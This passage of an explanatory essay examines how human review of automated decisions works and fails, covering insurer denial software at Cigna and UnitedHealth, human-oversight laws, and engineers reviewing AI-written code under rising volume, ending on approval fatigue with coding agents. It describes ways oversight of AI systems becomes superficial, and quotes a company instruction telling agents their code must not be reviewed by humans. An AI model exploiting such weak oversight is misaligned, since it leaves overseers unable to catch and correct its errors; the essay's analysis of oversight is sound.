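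But clinicians had good reasons to write notes that avoided red signals. A red signal interrupted their work, and their managers ranked them by how many they left unresolved. Some clinicians may have learned which phrases prevented a pop-up, or filled in more of a field before leaving it. Either habit would lower the number of first checks that came back red without any change in care.

Clinicians with the tool wrote about 100 characters more than the others at the start of the study and about 110 more at the end, so the length of their notes does not settle the question. A second set of ratings provides better evidence. The researchers gave the physicians' instructions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Treatment errors fell by 13% in the physicians' ratings and by 22% and 19% in the models' ratings. History errors fell by 32% in the physicians' ratings and by 46% in the models'. Korom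 and colleagues acknowledge that this could be an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people aim for it. If clinicians had learned to write notes that satisfy one language model, other language models might well rate those notes too highly.

The models agreed with the physicians slightly more often than the physicians agreed with each other, so their ratings are not obviously poor, and they rated far more visits. But agreement on individual visits does not rule out bias in the comparison between groups, because only one group had practised writing for a similar model.

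Both explanations are probably partly true. The physicians' ratings are some evidence that clinicians really learned, and the models' larger estimates suggest that some of the improvement was in how clinicians wrote. Penda could test whether the new habits last without the pop-ups by hiding the signals from randomly chosen clinicians for a few weeks, after they had used the tool for months. If the habits lasted, their first checks would stay green. To learn whether clinicians had changed their care or only their notes, Penda could send actors to pose as patients with rehearsed symptoms, and compare what each clinician asked, examined and prescribed with what she wrote down.

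## Doctors who sign off health insurance denials

American health insurers often use software to pick out bills they may refuse to pay, and a doctor who has never met the patient signs the refusals. At Penda, by contrast, software checks the decisions of clinicians who have just examined the patient.

An insurer can review care at three points. Before treatment, it may require prior authorisation, meaning the patient's doctor must ask whether it will pay. During treatment, it can decide how many more days of care to cover, for example in a nursing home. After treatment, it can review the bill. It may refuse for an administrative reason, such as a missing code, or because it considers the care medically unnecessary. According to the investigative news organisation ProPublica, many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

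Insurers call these doctors medical directors. A nurse usually screens the claim first. Regulators told ProPublica that they expect the medical director to examine the patient's records, check the coverage policy and use their own expertise. Payments don't need a doctor's approval. The medical director's review is meant to catch wrongful denials, and when it misses one, the patient or the clinic usually bears the cost rather than the insurer.

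### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a system used by Cigna, which covers or administers health plans for about 18 million people. Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, and the diagnoses for which it will cover each one. Software compares the codes on a bill with this list. Cigna automatically pays claims that match and sends the rest to a medical director, who can sign the denial. The patient has already had the treatment, which typically costs a few hundred dollars.

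According to internal documents that the reporters saw, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. That would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds per claim, compared with about 2,000 hours, roughly a full working year, at one minute per claim.

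Cigna disputes much of this. The table compares its answers with the claims of former employees and of patients who sued the company. The patients' claims come from the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). Cigna's answers come from a company press statement (2023), an undated fact page on the company's side of the story, Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, and the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), in which both sides summarised their positions for the court.

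| Question | Former employees or plaintiffs | Cigna |
|---|---|---|
| What does the doctor see? | No patient records | The procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information sent with the claim |
| How long does a review take? | 1.2 seconds on average | That figure is inaccurate |
| How many claims arrive together? | Hundreds or thousands, according to the plaintiffs | At most 50, for individual review |
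| Is PxDx an algorithm? | Yes | No, it only matches codes |
| What happens to most claims? | Doctors deny huge numbers in bulk | Cigna pays 94% of those it checks automatically |

Doctors can still deny claims without careful review when batches are limited to 50. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, adding that it took about 10 seconds to deny 50 claims.

The two sides disagree much more about the speed of the review than about what the doctor reads. Cigna's description of the review doesn't mention the patient's medical record. Without that record, a medical director can check that the software matched the codes correctly, but has little evidence beyond what the software already had. The child protection workers in Allegheny could avoid being misled by a wrong score because they could open the family's history. A medical director who spent five minutes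 on the same few codes might still miss most wrongful denials.

If the 94% figure held during the two months in 2022, PxDx checked about five million claims and Cigna paid 4.7 million of them without delay. That is useful to patients and clinics, but it isn't enough to tell whether the doctors exercised judgement. The rate at which medical directors looked at a mismatch and decided to pay would be better evidence, and Cigna's published figures do not include it.

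In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to decide whether certain services were medically necessary. Most programmers would call a program that matches codes an algorithm, though Cigna is right that this is not machine learning. A doctor who signs the results without seeing the patient's record would have the same difficulty if a modern AI system had produced them.

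### What the court has decided so far

Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and on 31 March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd ruled on the company's request to dismiss the case. At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. Such a ruling does not decide who is right, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) notes, so Drozd did not determine whether doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim.

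The plaintiffs said their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because its doctors used the system. Drozd rejected that reading in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that such a promise cannot mean that an algorithm decides "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also allowed a claim to proceed under a California law that lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, deny care as medically unnecessary. He reasoned that, if the allegations are true, a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

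Cigna won on other points. Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified plan terms entitling them to the money. He also dismissed the PxDx claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named. Even people who sue over an automated denial may not know whether the software was involved. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that these three had received none. The plaintiffs offered no evidence against this, so Drozd treated it as undisputed.

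The remaining claims are for unfair competition under California law and for breach of fiduciary duty, which is an insurer's legal duty to follow the plan and act in its members' interests. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026 and had used technology-assisted review to select some of them. Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is under way in Connecticut.

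### UnitedHealth and the predicted length of stay

The tool nH Predict, from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient leaving hospital with about six million earlier patients and estimates how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need. Such a prediction can affect whether the patient gets the care at all, whereas PxDx affects who pays for care already received.

In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, two families allege that the company used these predictions to cut off care. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that, according to internal documents, naviHealth set staff a 2023 target of keeping stays within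 1% of the predicted number of days, and that those who missed it risked discipline.

For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours, so a single extra day would break the target. Perhaps naviHealth applied the target to each employee's average instead. An employee with 100 such patients could then allow 20 extra days in total, and one patient who needed three more weeks would exceed that. Either way, employees could rarely depart from the prediction, however good their reasons.

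When the families sued, UnitedHealth told reporters that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It said that nH Predict helps inform families and care providers about what a patient may need, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. This reply and the report about the target could both be accurate, because a prediction that is officially advisory can still determine the length of most stays if staff risk punishment for departing from it.

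The court has not decided between these accounts. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim let the breach of contract claims continue. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over information about how it built nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors, who sat on its AI review board and how much it had expected to save by buying naviHealth. The order is not a finding that the company did anything wrong. Over the summer the case moved towards a decision on whether the families can represent a larger class. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar lawsuit.

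A target like this would also make the tool's feedback unreliable. If staff end payment on the predicted day, many patients will leave on that day, and the prediction will look accurate. If developers then add these stays to the database, they will train the tool partly on its own predictions. To find out whether patients left too early, someone would have to check how they did afterwards, for example how many fell or returned to hospital.

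### Why a qualified doctor may add nothing

Medical directors are licensed doctors, so money may explain a review that checks nothing better than a lack of medical training, which is an unlikely cause. In the invoice example, catching an error saved the wholesaler $500, whereas an insurer that catches a wrongful denial has to pay the claim. Unless the insurer expects an appeal, a fine or a lawsuit, a careful review costs it money for both the doctor's time and the treatment.

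ProPublica describes a 2014 Cigna presentation about a nerve test that the company was then covering without review. Officials expected that adding the test to the PxDx list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added it. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, those reviews would have cost $5.3 million, more than twice the expected saving, so the plan made financial sense only if a doctor's review cost far less than $135.

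Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who led the development of PxDx, defends it by arguing that manual review adds administrative expense to medicine and that the list blocks care Cigna considers unnecessary or harmful. This is a reasonable argument for automating some denials. If doctors write the list well, reading every file may change few decisions, and customers would pay for it. But the argument does not justify telling patients that a medical director has made the decision. It also means that the list itself needs checking, which an insurer can do with a sample of cases.

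According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. A doctor who requested a hundred medical records would look slow and get no credit for finding ten wrongful denials among them. An insurer could instead add old claims with known answers to each doctor's queue, as a screening programme could do with mammograms, and score doctors on how many wrongful denials they catch. But the insurer would have to be willing to find more wrongful denials, because it would have to pay those claims.

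### What an appeal can teach

If medical directors rarely overrule the software, appeals become the insurer's main source of feedback on its denials. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, told ProPublica that, from a cost perspective, it made sense to deny all the claims and see which came back on appeal.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, was one of those who appealed. In 2021 his doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing the pain in his bones, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, calling the test "not medically necessary". When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records did not show an earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to detect one. Seven months after the blood test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna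 paid.

This appeal settled one bill. If Cigna's list had no entry for a first vitamin D test in a patient with bone pain, adding one would also have helped every later patient in the same position. Someone would first have had to pass the reviewer's reasons to the people who maintain the list, and ProPublica does not report whether anyone did.

Other successful appeals need different fixes. In the *Joint Scheduling Report*, Cigna's lawyers write that its medical directors can and do overturn denials when they receive information showing that the care was necessary. Then the list may be right and the original claim incomplete, so the fix is a clearer form. If an insurer records only "overturned", or records an override without a reason, it cannot tell whether the cause was missing information, a bad rule or a careless review.

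Few people appeal. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would get no feedback. The plaintiffs put the share at about 0.2%, but that figure comes from a study of insurance sold on public marketplaces, and the plaintiffs had insurance through their employers. Patients who don't appeal may think the insurer was right, or they may have decided that a few hundred dollars isn't worth months of letters.

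### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. Social media posts misreported this as the AI having "a 90% error rate", as HEALTH CARE un-covered points out. But the plaintiffs also allege that only 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if every appeal ruling was correct, the appeals would prove that 0.18% of denials were wrong and leave 99.8% unexamined.

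Better figures exist for Medicare Advantage as a whole. These are private plans that the American government pays to provide Medicare, its health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. In 2023 the plans decided nearly 50 million requests for prior authorisation and denied 3.2 million. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and the plans overturned more than 80% of those. Taking the figure as exactly 80%, the denials divide as follows:

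| Denials | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed and overturned | 307,200 | 9.6% |
| Appealed and upheld | 76,800 | 2.4% |
| Never appealed | 2,816,000 | 88.0% |

If all the appeal rulings were correct, between 9.6% and 97.6% of all denials were wrong. The share was 9.6% if every denial that nobody appealed was right, and 97.6% if all of those denials, which made up 88% of the total, were wrong. The appeal figures alone cannot narrow this range.

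The true share depends on who appeals. Let w be the share of denials that are wrong, and let a and b be the chances that someone appeals a wrong denial and a right one. The appeal figures require that w × a = 9.6% and (1 − w) × b = 2.4%. Many combinations fit:

| Share of denials that are wrong | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of right denials appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 100% | 2.7% |
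| 30% | 32% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 12% | 12% |
| 97.6% | 9.8% | 100% |

The first and last rows are implausible. People who treat the overturn rate as an error rate are assuming the third row, in which patients appeal right and wrong denials equally often. Patients with a strong case probably appeal more often, because their doctors encourage them and supply the evidence. If so, fewer than 80% of denials are wrong. However, the patients with the greatest need may be the least able to appeal. A 91-year-old man with a broken leg may accept a wrong denial that a healthier person would contest.

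The rulings may not all be correct either. A plan may reverse a denial because paying is cheaper than arguing, or uphold one that is wrong, as Cigna first did with van Terheyden's blood test. An appeal can also succeed because of evidence the first reviewer never had. The patient did need the care, but the reviewer may have decided sensibly based on the file they had.

High overturn rates are still a warning. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed denials of nursing-home stays ended in approval, and 97% when naviHealth had processed the request. Rates this high mean that the initial review fails for almost everyone who contests it, whether through bad judgement or missing records, but they don't show how it treats people who don't appeal.

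### Auditing the denials that nobody appealed

An independent body could address this by auditing a random sample of 400 denials that nobody appealed. It would obtain the full medical records and ask doctors who don't work for the insurers whether the care was necessary. The doctors shouldn't be told what the insurer decided, and the audit should include approved claims so that they can't guess.

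Suppose the doctors find that 120 of the 400 denials, or 30%, were wrong. The 95% Wilson interval runs from about 26% to 35%. Adding the denials overturned on appeal gives an estimate for all denials of

9.6% + 0.88 × 30% = 36%

with a range from about 32% to 40%. An audit of 400 cases would therefore replace a range of 88 percentage points with one of about 8. If each case took a doctor half an hour, the denials would need 200 hours, and the approved claims would take more time. A single insurer or a single type of care would need its own sample, because a national average could hide a very bad list.

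That range accounts only for chance. Doctors also disagree about what care is necessary, as the panel rating Penda's visits often did, so two doctors should judge each case and a third should settle disagreements. It would also help to ask them whether the patient needed the care and whether the insurer could have known this from the information it had. The first answer measures the harm to patients. The second shows whether the insurer misjudged the case or failed to obtain the records, since these problems need different fixes.

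### Laws that require a human

Several laws now prohibit software from denying care by itself. The table compares five sets of rules. The Arizona and WISeR entries are based on Mondaq, a website that publishes articles by law firms.

| Rule | Who must decide | What it requires of the review |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed physician or another competent licensed professional | Consider the patient's own history and circumstances |
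| Arizona's HB 2175 | A medical director | Review each denial individually and use independent medical judgement |
| Federal rules for Medicare Advantage | A physician or another professional with relevant expertise | Consider the patient's history, the treating doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes |
| WISeR, a federal pilot | A licensed clinician | Apply standard, transparent and evidence-based procedures |
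| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | No particular profession | Be able to understand, override and stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias |

SB 1120 took effect in January 2025 and strengthened the older California law at issue in the Cigna case. The new law applies to artificial intelligence, algorithms and other software tools, so an insurer can't avoid it by arguing that its system only matches codes. But many large employers pay for their workers' care themselves and hire an insurer only to run the plan, and federal law largely exempts these plans from state insurance rules.

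The federal rules for Medicare Advantage plans took effect in 2024. In guidance that February, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, said a plan may use an algorithm to assist a decision but must base the decision on the individual patient. Under the guidance, a plan may not end payment based only on a prediction of how long a patient will need care. The Lokken family alleges a practice very close to this, though Lokken's care took place before the rules applied.

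WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, brings similar review to traditional Medicare, where prior authorisation has been rare. The pilot began in six states on 1 January 2026 and is due to last six years. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for services that CMS considers prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. CMS says that licensed clinicians make every decision not to pay. The companies can receive up to 20% of the savings from denied care.

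Early figures come from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. It alleges that reviewers in Texas have approved a much smaller share of requests than the roughly 92% that Medicare Advantage plans approve. That could mean wrongful denials, but CMS picked these services because it expected many unjustified requests, so a low approval rate would be unsurprising even if every decision were right. Mondaq also gives figures of 62% and 84% from the EFF's complaint, but its wording doesn't make clear what each one measures, and a random audit would be more informative than either.

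Article 14 of the EU AI Act puts a duty on developers as well as reviewers, requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. A separate article requires the organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers listed uses such as decisions by public authorities on eligibility for healthcare. A private insurer's review of individual claims is not clearly on the list, and software that only follows fixed rules written by people, as PxDx seems to, probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI.

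None of these rules sets a minimum review time or a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An insurer could meet the wording of the rules by having a doctor open every file and agree with the software every time.

### Does requiring a human help?

Ben Green thinks such rules can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, the presence of a person makes a faulty system look acceptable, which lets agencies and vendors adopt it and blame the reviewer when it fails.

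Green wrote about governments, but Cigna's defence fits his second point well. The company cited its doctors' role as the reason its process complied with the plans and with California law. His first point is weaker as a general rule, since workers in Allegheny and Colorado seemed to make better decisions than a score alone would have. Medical directors who sign PxDx denials appear to have neither the extra information nor the time that those workers had.

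Requiring a human also helped the patients suing Cigna, whether or not doctors caught errors. They would have had much weaker grounds for challenging the process without the promise of a medical director and California's physician rule. These requirements may not have protected the patients when Cigna denied their claims, but they could be enforced in court afterwards.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) calls oversight meaningful if a person's active involvement improves the system's decisions, and effective if it makes outcomes better, for example by preventing harm. A signature alone meets neither definition. The reviewer needs enough time to react, an interface that makes it practical to intervene, an explanation of the system's output with some indication of its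 reliability, and real authority to disagree. The EDPS warns that people may let a recommendation stand because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves right.

If the allegations are true, PxDx gives reviewers too little time and information, and the naviHealth target undermines reviewers' authority. More training would not fix these problems. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding alone, and to apply safeguards accordingly, when people rely heavily on its recommendations. An insurer that followed this advice could not cite its medical directors' sign-off as proof that PxDx was safe.

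Green goes further and would shift the burden of proof to government agencies. He argues that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and that the public should be able to review and reject that case. Under this rule, CMS would have had to show how many wrongful denials its clinicians catch before starting WISeR. Almost three months after the reviews began, the EFF was still suing for records of the pilot's safeguards.

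## Engineers who review code written by AI

An engineer who approves a colleague's code is better placed to check what she approves than the medical directors who sign insurance denials. She can open the whole change and all the code around it, and her own company usually bears the loss if the code fails. She mainly lacks time, because AI tools now write code faster than people can read it.

### From proposed change to approval

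An engineer normally proposes a change to a program in a pull request instead of editing the live version. The pull request shows every line to add or remove, and automated tests run on it. One or more colleagues read the change and comment on particular lines. The engineer replies and revises until a reviewer approves the change or someone closes the pull request. The team then merges an approved change, which means adding it to the shared code. If the change later causes trouble, the team can revert it by merging another change that undoes it.

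Besides catching errors, code review is meant to spread knowledge through the team and share ownership of the code, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026).

A test can catch only the failures that someone thought to test for. Suppose an online shop asks an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to write code that retries failed card payments. The agent writes the code and some tests, which all pass. A senior engineer remembers that the bank's system sometimes takes the money and then loses the connection before confirming. The shop would treat that payment as failed and charge the customer again. She comments that each retry must carry the original payment's reference number so the bank can recognise a duplicate.

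She can also ask whether the shop needs the change at all, whether it duplicates existing code, and whether it copies an old pattern the team is trying to remove. Engineers told Newman and colleagues that AI often has trouble with this last point in programs that mix old and new patterns. But reviewers miss errors too. One engineer described an AI-written fix that solved its problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after merging the fix.

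### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company gave its engineers a year to double the number of changes they merged per person, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

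| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Changes merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI may not account for all of the increase, since He and colleagues' main estimate is that using AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46, and other things changed at the company in those months. Whatever the cause, each reviewer had about twice as many changes to review, because the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

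People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed also rose. For every 100 changes the company used to receive, it now received 310. People reviewed about 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number without human review rose from about 11 to 99. Most of the extra human reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled.

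### What merge and revert rates can show

He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although the share of changes that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before. They reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, since reverts should have become more common if reviewers had begun to let through many changes that immediately broke things.

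A steady merge rate is weak evidence that people are reviewing well. Suppose that 10 of every 100 changes are faulty. A reviewer who blocks nine of the faulty changes and a reviewer who blocks nine changes at random both merge 91%, but the first lets one faulty change through and the second lets through about nine.

Revert rates can miss faulty changes, because a team reverts a change only if someone notices the failure, connects it to that change and decides to undo it rather than repair it. Code that is hard to maintain may never cause a revert. The double charge in the payment example might surface weeks later as a customer's complaint, and the team might fix it with a new change.

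The share of changes that are reverted can also fall while the number of failures rises. He and colleagues estimate that, at the company's April 2026 level of AI use, developers made 1.8 times as many changes as they would have without AI, and reverts per developer were 1.4 times as high. Reverts per 100 changes would therefore be 22% lower, but customers would face 40% more reverts per developer. Bug fixes per developer rose more, to 2.6 times the level without AI. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. To measure what share of faults reviewers catch, the company would need to plant known errors in the review queue, like the test cases proposed for radiologists.

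### A reviewer's week

A senior engineer who reviews 50 changes a week at 30 minutes each needs 25 hours. If the volume rises to 2.09 times that level, she receives about 104 changes and needs 52 hours. If she still has only 25 hours, she can spend about 14 minutes on each change.

The changes have also grown, from a median of 35 lines to 61 at He and colleagues' company. A reviewer who spent 30 minutes on the earlier median change had 51 seconds for each line, while one who spends 14 minutes on the current median change has 14 seconds.

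The engineer could instead give 50 changes the full 30 minutes and leave the rest unread. Suppose that a full review catches 80% of faulty changes and that the detection rate falls in proportion to the time spent. Skimming everything then catches about 38% of the faulty changes, and so does careful reading of 50 chosen at random. But if the team can pick 50 that contain four-fifths of the faulty ones, careful reading catches 64%. Selective review is therefore only as good as the team's ability to predict where the faults are. (If the first few minutes of a review catch most of what it will ever catch, skimming does better than this.)

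### Who reviews AI-written changes in open source

Open-source projects publish their code and most of their review discussions, so researchers can study thousands of projects without a company's permission. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 changes written by AI agents in popular projects on GitHub, a website where developers share code. It found no recorded review for 61% of the changes, reviews only by AI tools for 23%, and some human participation for 16%.

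These figures don't show that people neglect AI-written code in particular. Duma and colleagues compared changes within the same projects and found that people took part in reviewing 30% of those written by agents and 31% of those written by humans. They also had to count silent approvals as no review.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written changes. This is much more reassuring than the result from Duma and colleagues, but both can be true. Agarwal and colleagues counted only merged changes and followed them over time, whereas Duma and colleagues also included changes that nobody accepted.

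It is also hard to decide who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the agent-written changes in Agarwal and colleagues' data, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. The equivalent figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. Treating the developer as the author seems closer to the purpose of review, since someone who wrote the agent's instructions may not notice what is missing from them.

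*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises two studies of how people review AI-generated code. Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Haider and Zimmermann sorted 19,450 comments on code changes made by AI agents into 12 themes. Reviewers often commented on documentation, restructuring, style, testing and security, as well as on whether the code worked.

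People also give a different kind of feedback when an agent wrote the code. In projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, Duma and colleagues classed 26% of people's comments on agents' changes as commands to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% of comments on human-written changes. A person who gives an agent a command may have examined the code closely or hardly at all, so the number of comments is a poor measure of oversight.

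### How reviewers inside companies see it

In company data, however, He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of review for AI-written changes after the order to double output. These changes did attract about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging, after adjustment for author, month and size of change. The company decided which changes to label as AI-written, so the label may also reflect differences in difficulty.

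Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 engineers, most of them chosen for heavy reviewing loads, and surveyed 2,590 people at a large multinational software company. The table shows answers from the 322 respondents who compared their current work with their work before AI-assisted coding.

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| My review has shifted towards design and intent | 71% | 14% |
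| I spend more effort checking that changes address the right problem | 56% | 15% |
| Authors discuss design with me less in advance | 44% | 20% |
| Code review drains me more than before | 56% | 24% |
| Reviews feel less like mentoring | 62% | 19% |

The shift towards design may be good, because senior engineers contribute most on design and tools can handle spelling and formatting. But some of the shift is forced on reviewers. They said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes, and one engineer said of impatient authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Of the reviewers, 47% said they fell short of the thoroughness they wanted more often than before, while 19% said less often.

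Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality and speed of their reviewing. Yet those who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume, and if anything slightly harder, perhaps because people turn to AI when they have a long queue. These are opinions from one company, and only 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. The survey also contradicted the interviews on some points. For example, the interviewees with heavy review loads complained that code authors ignored their comments, while survey respondents said this happened less often than before.

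### Amazon's outages in March 2026

In early March 2026, some customers could not check out or see prices on Amazon's shopping site. Amazon blamed a software deployment. On 10 March, the Financial Times reported that the company had called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. According to the story, which Ars Technica carried as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors and mentioned new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were not yet fully established.

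*‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives two accounts of what Amazon did next. According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shopping site's technology, announced that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve their AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Rogelberg that it had no such requirement and that the meeting was a regular weekly one. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code.

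The next day, Fortune (2026) added, citing the Financial Times, that someone had removed the reference to AI-assisted changes from the document before the meeting. Fortune also quoted Amazon's explanation that the one incident happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

The two accounts of the cause overlap more than they seem to, because an engineer who follows an agent's advice but types the code themselves has made an AI-assisted change that contains no AI-written code. The accounts of the approval rule contradict each other, and the public reports don't show which is right.

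Amazon slowed down some changes. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes temporary measures meant to add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 of the systems that matter most to shoppers. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report of internal documents, attributes that phrase to Treadwell.

A rule requiring senior approval would add work for the people with the least time, and it might not have prevented the wiki incident. A senior engineer who knew the system well could have spotted the bad advice, but one who relied on the same wiki would have approved it. Correcting the wiki would help everyone who consulted it later, including the agents.

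### Should people still read every change?

Some companies have already stopped having engineers review code written by AI. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The argument is that human review has become the slowest step, and that much of it was superficial anyway. Automated tests and AI reviewers can check every change at any hour without getting tired, and a team can improve them whenever they miss something.

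He and colleagues' results give this position some support, because automated review largely took over at their company without a rise in the share of reverts. But people still reviewed two-thirds of the changes, so the results don't show what would happen if nobody did. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 54% said that AI comments missed some important issues at least half the time. If one model writes the code and a similar model reviews it, both may lack information about the bank's lost connections.

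Newman and colleagues report that Debian, an open-source operating system, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every change, both for security and so that someone is responsible. Many projects have milder rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, and 74% required human involvement.

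Rahman and colleagues' own survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries suggests that accountability should begin with the author. Respondents did not reject AI-written changes on principle, but they wanted a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond passing tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. When these are missing, the reviewer has to do the author's work too. Respondents in Newman and colleagues' survey had similar priorities, and the measure they most often chose as helpful was having authors check their own changes before submitting them.

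People disagree partly because they have different kinds of software in mind. A fault in an internal reporting tool is a nuisance, while a fault in an operating system can affect millions of people. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. They conclude that whether review gets better or worse depends on the team's expertise and how it organises the work, rather than on AI itself. The theory is based on opinions and still needs testing, but it could explain why studies of different projects disagree.

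Reviewers cannot realistically read all the code carefully once its volume doubles and their number stays the same. He and his colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. A random audit of the unreviewed changes, as suggested for the wholesaler's unreviewed invoices, would show whether the rule for choosing them works.

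### Approval fatigue

Engineers who work with coding agents review finished changes, but they may also be asked for permission before an agent runs a command, edits a file or connects to another system. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that these requests cause approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving. If 99 of 100 requests are harmless, an engineer who always clicks "yes" is rarely wrong, so she has little reason to notice that she has stopped reading.

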